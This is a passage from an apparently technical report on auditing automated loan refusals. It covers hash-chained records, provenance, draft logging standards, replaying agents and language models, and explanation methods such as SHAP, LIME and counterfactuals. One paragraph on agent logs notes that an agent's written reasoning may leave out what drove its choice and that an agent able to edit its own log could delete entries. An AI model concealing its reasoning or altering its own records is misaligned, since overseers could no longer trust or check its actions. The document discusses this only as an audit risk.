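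The edit changes the hash of record 102 and therefore every later hash in the chain. A manager who controls the whole database could recalculate those hashes so that the chain looks intact again. To make this detectable, the lender has to give the latest hash at regular intervals to somebody it doesn't control, such as an outside auditor or a time-stamping service. If the auditor received 94b2 for record 103 on the evening of the refusal and the lender's database now gives 2f6d for it, somebody has changed that record or an earlier one. The auditor can hold the hash without seeing any applicant's data.

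A hash protects a record only once it has been deposited outside the lender, so a lender that deposits hashes once a month has up to a month to alter its records first. A hash chain can't reveal a decision that the lender never entered, so the auditor should compare the number of records with a count from another source, perhaps the number of applications received or letters posted. The chain also doesn't show whether the inputs were true. If the stranger's missed payments were in the file at 10:41, an auditor can use the hash years later to confirm that they were there. That is useful evidence about the lender's process, but it doesn't show that the applicant missed a payment.

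### Beyond the model: decision provenance and reviewability

Several organisations handled the data behind the refused loan. A bank reported the missed payments, a credit agency stored them, a matching program wrongly attached them to the applicant, and a model from an outside provider scored the result. The lender's record starts when the agency's reply arrives, so it contains the false match but not the reason for it.

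*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes recording how data moves through the whole chain of systems that leads to a decision. Provenance means the documented origin and handling of data, and scientists already use it to make their computations reproducible (*Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, 2021). Decision provenance captures who supplied the data, how each component processed it and who received it. It also captures the circumstances, such as system configurations, business processes and the stage a piece of work had reached.

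For the refused loan, the agency's entry would carry a reference to the matching step, with the program's version and the fields it compared. An auditor might see that the program had matched on surname and postcode and ignored the date of birth. But the proposal depends on cooperation between firms that may be competitors or have no contract with each other. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* cites, as one reason for the idea, the lack of visibility when data crosses technical and administrative boundaries. In 2021 it still described using provenance for general accountability as an emerging area.

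*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh, defines a process as reviewable if its records let someone assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole. It divides the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and calls for records of human and organisational choices at each stage, as well as of the technology.

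The lender also suspects that the training labels are wrong. Record 102 could not confirm this, however complete it is, because the labels were fixed long before the applicant applied. The evidence would be in the records of model building, the stage at which somebody chose the definition of a bad loan. Commissioning records might contain the reason for a threshold of 600, and investigation records would show whether earlier applicants had complained about the same mismatch and what the lender did about it. A firm can save effort by writing most of this down once for each model and linking every decision record to it. Tracing the history of the training data requires data lineage, which follows datasets rather than single decisions.

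### What developers log in practice

*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines what software developers record when no one requires them to. Continuous auditing, which checks a system as it runs rather than once a year, depends on logs. The researchers chose 20 Python libraries for tasks such as measuring fairness, protecting privacy and explaining predictions. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that import these libraries, discarded tutorials and student work, and kept 85.

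Those projects contained 5,733 calls to the libraries, of which 5,120 were for privacy and 118 for fairness. The researchers also randomly sampled 382 of 44,877 discussions of bugs and requests in a larger set of machine-learning projects. They found that 31 touched on any of these concerns, and about ten dealt with transparency or explanation.

Developers commonly log a model's performance, such as its average error during training. The relevant finding is that they did not routinely log group fairness measures, the parameters that specify the strength of a privacy protection, or SHAP values, which divide one prediction among its features. A program can calculate SHAP values, display them in a chart, and then discard them. If the lender's software did this, the letter to the applicant might list two reasons that nobody could later trace to a calculation.

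Foalem and colleagues selected projects that already used these libraries, so their developers had presumably thought about responsible AI more than most, which makes the gap more striking. But public code on GitHub is poor evidence of how a bank's systems work, because banks have legal duties to keep records and don't publish their software. The researchers also emailed 2,735 contributors to check their proposed list of things to log. Only 22 replied, and 13 of those were researchers, so the support they found for the list is weak. The metrics on the list also serve a different purpose from most of record 102, since a lender could log its approval rates by group every night and still lose the date of birth on the agency's entry.

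### The draft logging standards

Two draft standards are meant to settle what a log should contain. The international bodies ISO and IEC put one of them, draft 24970, to a vote in November 2025. Under that draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log entry can include a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person that generated it, a code for the type of event, a severity level, and a "payload" with the actual data, such as input features and output values. These fields could hold nearly everything in the record for the refused loan, but the draft doesn't require the lender to fill them in. It makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log, and it requires links between related entries only where they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

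The log contents that the draft requires seem better suited to investigating a crash than to explaining the refused loan. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause summary from the German electrical engineering association, logs must capture error codes and messages, their severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. In the loan case, the model received well-formed data and returned a number without triggering an error message. The draft does list a user's request and its outcome among the events that can trigger an entry, so the refusal might well appear in the log, but how much of its content is recorded would depend on the provider.

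*AI trustworthiness framework*, a companion draft from the European standards body CEN, refers to the ISO/IEC text and deals directly with Article 12 of the AI Act. It defines traceability under that Article as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The lender's logs could meet this definition, because the scoring system was the approved version and was scoring a loan application, as intended. The definition does not cover whether the applicant had missed any payments.

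Other parts of the CEN draft could lead to fuller records. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights, including economic interference, as harm, and it requires the provider to choose a level of traceability based on the hazards it identifies. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must plan to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Logs without inputs would be hard to justify for a provider that took wrongful refusals seriously as a hazard, but easier for one that listed only outages and cyberattacks.

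Neither document was final in mid-2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the ISO/IEC text had reached the final-draft stage and the European one had gone out for comment. Smith explains that the international text supplies the technical specification, while the European one is supposed to provide the link to the AI Act that gives firms a presumption of conformity. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists both as under development. The catalogue entries give publication dates of 30 May 2027 for the CEN draft and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of the ISO/IEC draft. If the committees keep to those dates, providers of credit-scoring systems will have about six months to adapt before the logging duties start.

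### Systems that are hard to replay

The lender's scoring model is easy to replay because it stays the same between releases and always gives the same score for the same inputs. Many newer systems lack one or both properties.

Some models update themselves as new data arrive. If such a model gives the same credit file a score of 560 at 10:41 a.m. and 604 at 3 p.m., the label "scoring model 7.2" no longer identifies which version of the model the lender ran. The lender could save a copy of the model at every update, which is cheap for a credit model of a few megabytes but very expensive for a language model of several hundred gigabytes. It could instead save one starting copy and every later update in order, then rebuild the model when an auditor asks, but the rebuilt model may differ slightly unless the lender also controls every source of randomness in training. It is simpler to let the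 model learn in the background and release a new numbered version once a day or once a month. Credit scoring loses little from the delay because loan outcomes emerge so slowly.

A language model can give different outputs for the same input, because it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and the software running it usually picks among them at random. Suppose the lender uses one to summarise files for its loan officers. On the day of the refusal, the summary included the missed payments but not the different date of birth on the agency's entry. When the auditor runs the same file again, the summary includes both. The lender can improve the chances of an exact replay by recording the settings, including the random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random picks. Even then, a word may change because of small rounding differences, which arise when the computer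 adds the same numbers in a different order. That order may depend on how busy the machine is.

The lender should therefore always store the summary that the officer read, since it may be impossible to reproduce. Replay is still useful, but as a statistical test. If the auditor runs the file 100 times and 70 of the summaries mention the date of birth, an officer who saw one of the other 30 missed it by chance, to the applicant's disadvantage. The lender would then have to explain why a borrower's prospects should depend on which summary the model happened to produce.

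A lender that uses a model only through a vendor's interface doesn't have the model it would need to rerun a past prediction. It can log the features it sends, the score it receives, the time, and any version name the vendor supplies. But the vendor might change the model without changing the name, or retire it. One precaution is to send the same fifty invented applications every morning. If their scores differ from the previous day's, the lender knows that something has changed, though not what. If the scores stay the same, the model could still have changed in ways that affect other kinds of applicant.

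A contract with the vendor offers better protection. The vendor can agree to keep every version of the model for as long as the lender must keep its own records, to rerun old cases on request, and to return a hash of the model file with each score. The hash reveals nothing about how the model works. If a regulator later obtains the file, it can use the hash to confirm that the file is the version the vendor named at the time. The hash doesn't prove that the vendor used that file to score the applicant, so the regulator has to replay the case to check.

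### Records of agents' actions

An agent works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as databases, web browsers and email. Suppose the lender has an agent prepare its loan files. The agent searches the credit agency's database for the applicant's name, gets three people with similar names, picks one, reads the bank statements, sends the features to the scoring model and drafts the letter. The score is 560, as before, but the agent picked the wrong person, at perhaps the second step of forty. A log of only the agent's task and final answer would omit that step.

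Each step needs its own small record of what the model received and produced, the exact request it sent to a tool and the tool's reply, the account and permissions it used, and any approval by a person. The record also needs the identifier of the step that led to it, because agents can pass work to other agents that run at the same time, and a list sorted only by time would mix the refused applicant's file with dozens of others. If every agent logs in through one shared account, an investigator may not be able to separate their records at all.

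Replaying an agent with its real tools connected might send the applicant a second refusal letter or get a different answer from the agency's database, which has changed since the original run. The auditor therefore has to disconnect those tools and have a program supply the recorded replies instead. This works as long as the agent makes the same requests as before. If it makes a new one, such as a search by date of birth, no recorded reply exists and the replay has to stop. The auditor can still read the record of the original run but can't reproduce it from start to finish.

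Many agents also write out a plan or some reasoning before they act. This text is worth keeping because an investigator could use a line such as "the second match looks right" to decide where to look next. But the model also generates this text, and it may leave out whatever determined the choice. The tool requests and replies are firmer evidence, provided that separate software records them. An agent that can edit its own log could delete an entry, by mistake or otherwise, before any hash protects it.

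### How much to keep

Storage is rarely an obstacle for ordinary credit decisions. If each record takes up 50 kilobytes and the lender receives a million applications a year, the total is 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. At the same volume, an agent that adds 50 kilobytes of new material at each of 40 steps produces 2 megabytes per case and 2 terabytes a year. But a language model often receives the whole history of its task again at every step, and a log that copies all of it each time would take about 41 megabytes per case and 41 terabytes a year. Storing each piece once and referring back to it avoids most of the extra storage.

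The larger costs are engineering and the people who interpret the results. ISO/IEC warn that logging adds complexity and can slow a system, and that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. In their draft, they ask for technical documentation that justifies limits on memory and processing power and specifies how the system handles a logging failure, such as a full memory. If logging fails, the safest choice for a lender is probably to hold new decisions until it works again, because an applicant can usually wait an hour for an answer and a refusal without a record may be impossible to defend or correct.

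Privacy is a harder limit. The record for the refused loan contains the applicant's income and debts, and also the missed payments of a stranger who never applied for a loan. A thief who stole a million such records would know a great deal about a country's borrowers. The usual remedy, which the ISO/IEC draft includes among its logging processes, is to remove identifying information. Here that would destroy the evidence of the mix-up, because only the name and date of birth on the agency's entry reveal it.

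Restricting access to these fields does less harm than deleting them. The lender can keep the identifying details in a separate encrypted store, let its developers work with the rest, and open the store only for a complaint or an inspection. VDE reports that the international draft takes a similar approach to outsiders, allowing third parties access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

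A lender can delete records without breaking a hash chain if the chain contains only each record's hash and the record itself is stored elsewhere. When the legal retention period ends, the lender deletes the record and leaves its hash in the chain. Somebody could then guess an applicant's details, calculate the hash and check whether it matches. To prevent this, the software needs to add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and the lender needs to delete that number along with the record.

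A regulator investigating discrimination needs to check whether the lender approved other people with the same debt ratio and missed payments as a refused applicant. This is impossible if the lender saves money by keeping full records of refusals only, because approved applicants seldom complain. Keeping full records of a random sample of approvals would cost far less than keeping them all and would still allow the comparison for common types of file. The sample might contain nobody with a rare combination, so the lender would do better to keep full records of every approval close to the threshold as well.

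## Explaining one prediction from its inputs: feature attributions and counterfactuals

A decision record lets an auditor confirm that the refused applicant's file produces a score of 560. It does not show how much the debt ratio and the missed payments each contributed, or which changes would have led the lender to approve the loan. A feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the result. The lender can produce either by running the model repeatedly on altered copies of the file, without following the model's internal calculation.

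### Dividing the score with Shapley values

The refused loan is hard to explain because the model takes off 30 points only when both entries are present. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, offers a rule for sharing out such points. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the payoff is the change in score. For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

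φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

S is any group of features that leaves out i (including the empty group), and |S| is the number of features in it. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have a reference applicant's values. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

The formula is easier to follow as a procedure. Start with the reference applicant, switch the features to the refused applicant's values one at a time, and note how far the score moves at each switch. Repeat this for every possible order and average the movements for each feature. Two features have only two orders:

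| Order | Debt ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 660 to 630: −30 | 630 to 560: −70 |
| Missed payments first | 620 to 560: −60 | 660 to 620: −40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −45 | −55 |

The two values add up to −100, the change from 660 to 560. Each feature's value includes half of the 30 points that the model subtracts for the combination.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, list four rules, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

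- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole difference in score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two features that always have the same effect get the same share.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two models' scores, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two models.

These are reasonable rules for dividing a total, but the resulting shares are easy to misread. If the lender tells the applicant that the missed payments lowered the score by 55 points, the applicant may conclude that the score would have been 615 without them, when the model would have produced 630. If the threshold were 620 instead of 600, the applicant would then wrongly think that removing the missed payments was not enough to reach it.

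The problem disappears if a model adds up points. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that a feature's Shapley value in such a model is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average, provided the features are independent. The house-price formula from the European Data Protection Supervisor adds 50 for each square metre. If the average home has 80 square metres, a home with 100 gets 20 × 50 = 1,000 for its size, whatever order the features are considered in. This is close to the method that the commentary on Regulation B describes for choosing the reasons in a refusal letter.

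### Compared with whom?

Every Shapley value depends on the reference. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who has a high debt ratio but no missed payments, and who scores 630. Both people have a high debt ratio, so its share is 0 and the missed payments get all of the −70. The reference can also be a group. As Merrick and Taly show, a feature's share is then the average of the shares it gets when the applicant is compared with each member.

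| Reference | Reference score | Debt ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither entry | 660 | −45 | −55 |
| High debt ratio only | 630 | 0 | −70 |
| Missed payments only | 620 | −60 | 0 |
| All applicants | 640 on average | −33 | −47 |

The last row assumes that 60% of all applicants have neither entry, 20% have only a high debt ratio, 10% have only missed payments and 10% have both.

All four rows are correct, but the main reason for the refusal is the missed payments in three and the debt ratio in the other. FinRegLab warns that the choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of method. The commentary on Regulation B lets American lenders compare an applicant either with everyone who applied or with people who only just passed. If the people who only just passed all score 620, with missed payments but no high debt ratio, the missed payments get a share of 0 and could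 be left out of the letter. The applicant would then not learn from the letter that a stranger's missed payments were on the file.

The lender should therefore store the reference with the other settings in the decision record. An auditor should also check whether the lender fixed the reference in advance, since a lender that chooses it case by case can influence which reason comes first.

### SHAP: estimating the values for hundreds of features

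With two features, the lender needs only four scores. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested explanation tools on a range of credit models, including two with 652 features each. The number of possible combinations of 652 features has 197 digits. Nobody can calculate a score for every combination, so lenders use estimates.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), and a popular software package for it has the same name. One way to estimate the Shapley values is to average over a few thousand random orders. Another, Kernel SHAP, scores a sample of combinations and fits a weighted sum to the results, with weights that Lundberg and Lee chose so that the fitted numbers are the Shapley values. In the refused loan, the fit must give exactly 660 for the reference and 560 for the applicant, and come as close as possible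 to the two scores in between, 630 and 620. The best solution is −45 for the debt ratio and −55 for the missed payments, the same as before.

An estimate from a sample has a margin of error. Suppose the fourth and fifth most important features have estimated values of −6.1 and −5.8, each with a margin of error of 1 point. A second run could easily reverse their order, and the letter would then list a different fourth reason. Merrick and Taly noted in 2019 that existing methods did not report this uncertainty, and proposed one that provides confidence intervals.

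To measure a feature's effect, SHAP needs the model's score when that feature is unknown, but most models can't score an incomplete record. The software therefore fills in the missing feature with values from other people's records and averages the resulting scores. It can take these values from any record, or only from records that match the applicant's known features. When features are correlated, the two options can give very different results.

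### Features that move together

Merrick and Taly illustrate the difference with a moving company whose model recommends every man and no women. Of its applicants, 50% are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who are not, and 10% are women who are not. The average score is 0.9 and a man who lifts well gets 1, leaving 0.1 to explain. If the software fills in blanks with values from any record, being male gets the whole 0.1. If it uses only records that match the inputs it has kept, being male and lifting well get 0.05 each, even though the model ignores lifting. This happens because every good lifter in this pool is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict the score.

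The second result would mislead an auditor looking for sex discrimination. But the same property can help detect a proxy, a feature that stands in for something the model is not allowed to use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders discriminate by neighbourhood and thereby by race. If an auditor adds race to the list of features and fills blanks only from matching records, race can receive a share even though the model never sees it.

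Filling blanks with values from any record avoids giving credit to unused features, but it creates files that could not exist. The software might combine one person's three missed payments this year with another person's total of zero missed payments ever. No such file appeared in the training data, so the model's score for it may be meaningless, but that score is still included in the average. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between crediting unused features and scoring impossible files a catch-22.

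They also show that duplicate features can change the result. Suppose the lender's data list the missed payments twice, as "missed payments" and "accounts in arrears", and the two entries always agree. If the software fills blanks from matching records, knowing either entry is as good as knowing both. There are now three features and six orders, and the averages are −50 for the debt ratio and −25 for each copy of the missed payments. The debt ratio is now the largest single factor, although the model gives every real applicant the same score as before. If the lender adds the two copies together, the debt ratio and the missed payments tie at −50. If the lender treats them as one feature from the start, the averages are −45 for the debt ratio and −55 for the missed payments, as before.

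Credit data contain many near-duplicate inputs, such as counts of payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. The lender has to decide which inputs to group before ranking them, and an auditor needs to see the grouping as well as the final ranking.

### LIME: a simple model around one applicant

Another common method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed to work with any model (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and has the model score each one. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula is usually a weighted sum of a few features, and its numbers serve as the explanation.

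For the refused loan, suppose removing an entry halves a copy's weight. The original file has a weight of 1, a copy with one entry removed has ½, and a copy with both removed has ¼. The best-fitting formula deducts 50 points for the debt ratio and 60 for the missed payments. It gives the applicant about 563, not 560, because a weighted sum has no term for the combination. If removing an entry instead cuts the weight to a tenth, the deductions are about 57 and 67. As the altered copies' weights shrink further, the deductions approach 60 and 70, the effects of removing each entry alone from the original file.

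An auditor therefore also needs to know the width chosen for this neighbourhood. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the result can also vary because LIME draws its copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no simple formula that fits if the model is highly irregular even close to the applicant, and they suggest reporting how good the fit is.

A poor fit could realistically occur in lending. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes a model that predicts default for people who both have more than two credit cards and use most of their available credit, but not for people with only one of these traits. A weighted sum can't represent that pattern, and the refused loan has a milder version of it.

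### From attributions to a refusal letter

A list of Shapley values for 652 features would be useless to most applicants, so lenders convert it into reason codes, short standard phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". According to Blattner and colleagues, lenders group related features, often by correlation or by subject, and match each group to a phrase. Software usually does the matching, based on decisions people at the lender have made about what to tell applicants.

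The letter must also cover reasons from outside the model. If a fixed rule excludes everyone with a bankruptcy on file, the bankruptcy is the reason for the refusal, and explaining the score is irrelevant.

In the simplest version of the refused loan, the letter might give "missed payments on credit accounts" and "debt too high in relation to income". Both phrases are accurate and easy to understand, but the applicant can't learn from them which accounts had the missed payments, how much each reason mattered, or that the combination took off an extra 30 points. Lenders leave out some of this detail deliberately, because broad phrases help them keep their methods from competitors. Blattner and colleagues point out that a lender may have to compress information about 100, 1,000 or 10,000 features into four codes. An auditor can't reconstruct the attributions from four codes, so the lender has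 to keep the attributions too.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would produce the desired result, rather than dividing the score among the inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the lender would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. They define the ideal counterfactual as the smallest such change.

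To find it, a computer searches for an altered file x′ that keeps this total as low as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x is the applicant's real file, x′ is the altered file, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered file, and y′ is the score the applicant needed. The first term penalises altered files that miss the target score, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The computer raises λ, the weight on hitting the target, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

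For the refused loan, removing the missed payments gives a score of 630, and lowering the debt ratio gives 620. The lender approves the loan in both cases, so "you would have been approved without the missed payments" and "you would have been approved with a lower debt ratio" are equally correct. The lender has to choose whether to send one or both.

The choice depends on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people. They measure this variation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median of everyone's distance from the median value. The applicant's debt ratio is 42% and the lender counts anything above 40% as high, so a reduction of 2 percentage points is enough. If the median absolute deviation for the debt ratio is 8 percentage points, the distance for this reduction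 is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.

The suggested measure fails for missed payments. Most people have none, so the median is zero, the median distance from it is also zero, and the formula divides by zero. The lender has to choose another divisor, and that choice determines which of two true statements the applicant receives. Suppose the file lists two missed payments. If the lender divides by 1, removing them has a distance of 2, and the closest change is to the debt ratio. If it divides by 10, the distance is 0.2, and removing the missed payments is the closest change.

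An applicant who is told only about the debt ratio may spend months paying down debt while another person's missed payments remain on their file by mistake. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals for reasons like this, and consider checking data for errors an important use of them.

Wachter and colleagues also tested how much the distance measure matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a distance measure that ignored the features' different scales, the search returned earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, although the five students had averages between 2.4 and 3.7. With the adjusted measure, it did not change those grades and gave plausible exam scores.

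For both Black students in the example, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the model's prediction depended on race. For the white students, it changed only the exam score. An auditor who saw only the white students' explanations might have concluded that race did not affect the predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference because a counterfactual shows only some of the facts a prediction depends on. They think large-scale statistical analysis is better for finding systematic bias.

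### How the tools performed on credit models

Blattner and colleagues, a team from FinRegLab and Stanford, ran the most detailed of these tests on lending. They trained models to predict serious default within two years, using credit bureau records of more than 600,000 Americans who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. Two of the models were simple, including a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) with 44 features. The two complex models, a neural network and XGBoost (a large collection of decision trees), used all 652 features. XGBoost ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter about 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression, so lenders have a commercial reason to want complex models.

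The researchers then picked 3,000 people with a predicted default risk above 10% and treated them as refused. Five technology companies used their own tools to list the four features that contributed most to each refusal, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

Nobody knew the correct answers, so the researchers tested the lists in two ways. They found the applicant with the most similar values on the four features and checked whether the model refused that person too. They also improved the values of the four features where possible, within the range in the data, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. For comparison, they did the same with four features chosen at random.

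| Model and source of the four features | Similar applicants the model approved | Average change in predicted risk, in percentage points | Refusals that became approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, SHAP | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex, LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex, random | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic, SHAP | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic, LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic, random | 27% | +1 | 2% |

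The SHAP rows cover the four tools that picked the features with the largest effect against the applicant. Two others also used SHAP but ranked features by the size of their effect, whether it helped or harmed the applicant. On the complex models, one of these picked features for which the model approved 24% of similar applicants. This small programming choice made the results much worse, and a lender that reported only "we use SHAP" would not have disclosed it.

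SHAP was clearly better than LIME on the complex models, where LIME did little better than chance. On the logistic regression, LIME had the larger effect when the researchers changed the features. This fits how LIME works, since its weighted sum can closely imitate a model that is itself built on a weighted sum.

In the test that compares similar applicants, a feature can do well merely because it tends to accompany low scores, even if the model doesn't use it. The test that changes the features avoids that problem but shows small effects when a model spreads its decision over hundreds of correlated inputs. SHAP did well on both tests, which is stronger evidence than either result alone. But for the complex models, the best tools agreed with each other on fewer than two of the four features, on average.

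The study is also a limited guide to lenders' letters. The data provider hid the names of some features, so the researchers could not test the step from attributions to reason codes. The models had not gone through a lender's usual repeated checks and revisions, and the companies may have changed their tools since 2023.

### Changes an applicant could make

Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to find a path to approval within a year for each of the 3,000 people, ideally with no more than four changes. The researchers told the companies which features could change in that time and by how much they usually did. A credit history, for instance, can get longer in a year but not shorter.

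For the logistic regression, the tools proposed an average of eight changes per person, and the model approved 80% of the altered files. For XGBoost, they proposed an average of 62 changes, and the model approved 36%. The most successful tool on XGBoost got 98% of its altered files approved but proposed an average of 235 changes per person. The least successful proposed four changes and got 7% approved. Nobody could follow a list of 235 changes, and 28% of the changes on those lists were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

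These figures are far below the 99% success rate that Davis and colleagues reported on a different dataset. This may be partly because Blattner and colleagues chose refused applicants at random, including many with no realistic chance of approval within a year. The refused borrower in the loan example is much closer to approval, with a debt ratio only 2 points too high.

For 25% to 37% of applicants, depending on the model, the changes suggested for getting approved involved none of the features given as reasons for their refusal. A lender therefore can't assume that accurate reasons are also good advice. The largest factor may be a bankruptcy from three years ago, which the applicant can't change, while a dozen smaller changes might be enough for approval. If a lender wants to give advice, it should run a separate search for such changes and label the result as advice.

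### What the model used and what happened in the world

The Shapley value of −55 for the missed payments describes how the model calculates its score. The value would be the same if someone else had missed the payments and they were recorded in the applicant's file by mistake, or if the extra penalty for the combination came from errors in the training labels rather than a real pattern among past borrowers. An auditor who confirmed the value would therefore still not know whether the applicant's score was justified.

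Counterfactuals can be misread in a similar way. "With a debt ratio of 40%, you would have scored 620" is a claim about the model on the day of the refusal, and an auditor can test it by rerunning that model on the altered file. It does not mean that the lender will approve the applicant once they pay down their debt. Blattner and colleagues describe an applicant who is advised to reduce credit card balances and does so by taking out personal loans, which improves one feature but worsens another. The lender may also have replaced its model by the time the applicant reapplies.

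Even if the advice works, it may not make the applicant a safer borrower. Suppose the debt ratio rose because the applicant lost a job, and a relative pays off some of the debt. The model's score rises to 620, but the applicant still has no salary.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave such causal links out of their method. They argue that an accurate causal model is very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that people who only want to check their data for errors don't need one. They are right about the refused applicant, because correcting the record of missed payments wouldn't change the debt ratio.

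*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends filling the blanks differently for different questions. To explain the model itself, the software can draw values without regard to the applicant's other features. To explain causes in the world, it also needs assumptions about which features influence which, for example that losing a job raises the debt ratio and not the other way round. Kumar and colleagues consider the results' sensitivity to these assumptions a serious limitation. Two analysts who disagree about the assumptions could attribute the same refusal to different causes, and replaying the decision would not show which analyst was right.

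## Whether an auditor can verify an explanation

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. The lender's letter is faithful if it gives the debt ratio and the missed payments as the reasons for the refusal, because changing either entry changes the score. If the letter instead cites the applicant's short time in their job, and the model ignores that feature, the letter is unfaithful even if it sounds reasonable.

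An explanation can be plausible, stable or useful without being faithful. It is plausible if readers find it convincing, stable if repeating the method gives the same result, and useful if the reader can act on it. The refused applicant never missed a payment, so the faithful explanation will seem implausible to them. Software that gave every refused applicant the reason "debt too high" would be stable but often wrong. Advice on how to qualify next time may be useful without explaining why the applicant was refused.

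### Changing the inputs and repeating the method

The most direct test of faithfulness is to change the features that the explanation names and see whether the output changes. An auditor who doubts the reason about the applicant's job can change the time in the job from six months to ten years and rerun the model. If the score is still 560, the reason was probably false.

An auditor can reject a good explanation this way. The Shapley value of −55 for the missed payments is correct, but removing them raises the score by 70 points, so an auditor who expected a rise of 55 would wrongly reject it. If the file lists the same missed payments twice, changing one entry may have no effect because the model can still use the other. The lender should therefore state in advance what its explanation predicts, and the auditor should change related features together.

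*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that requires more computation, in which the tester retrains the model with and without the supposedly important features. Outsiders often lack the access to do this. The retrained model also differs from the one used to refuse the loan, and it may make up for a missing feature by relying more on a related one.

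Running the explanation method again on the same file, or on a file with one trivial difference, tests whether its lists of reasons are stable. If the reasons change, at least some of the lists are unreliable. Consistent lists may still all contain the same error.

### When explanation methods disagree

An auditor can also run several explanation methods on one prediction and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found the results disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial under one method and against it under another.

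The researchers then measured the disagreement. One measure is the share of top features that two lists have in common. A stricter one is the share that also have the same position. If one method lists debt ratio, missed payments, income and age, and another lists missed payments, debt ratio, income and postcode, the lists share three of their four features, but only income has the same position.

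One study compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, perhaps because it had 20 features and the defendants' data had only seven. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both treated patches of the image as features, but the rankings of single pixels from two other methods had almost nothing in common.

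In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the refused loan, the missed payments lower the score by 55 points in the Shapley calculation, 60 in one version of LIME and 70 if the auditor removes only that entry, and each figure is the correct answer to a different question. Conflicting signs, as with the bankruptcy, are more worrying. Agreement is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since similar methods can share a flaw. It is weaker still if the firm has used the approach in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which trains models so that explanation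 methods agree more.

### What attributions cannot reveal

Better methods may not resolve this disagreement. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, cannot reliably answer some of the questions people use them to answer. These methods all follow two rules close to the efficiency and linearity rules for Shapley values.

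The reason is easiest to see in a model with one feature. Two invented models score applicants on their debt ratio alone:

| Debt ratio | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference applicant) | 660 | 660 |
| 40% | 570 | 550 |
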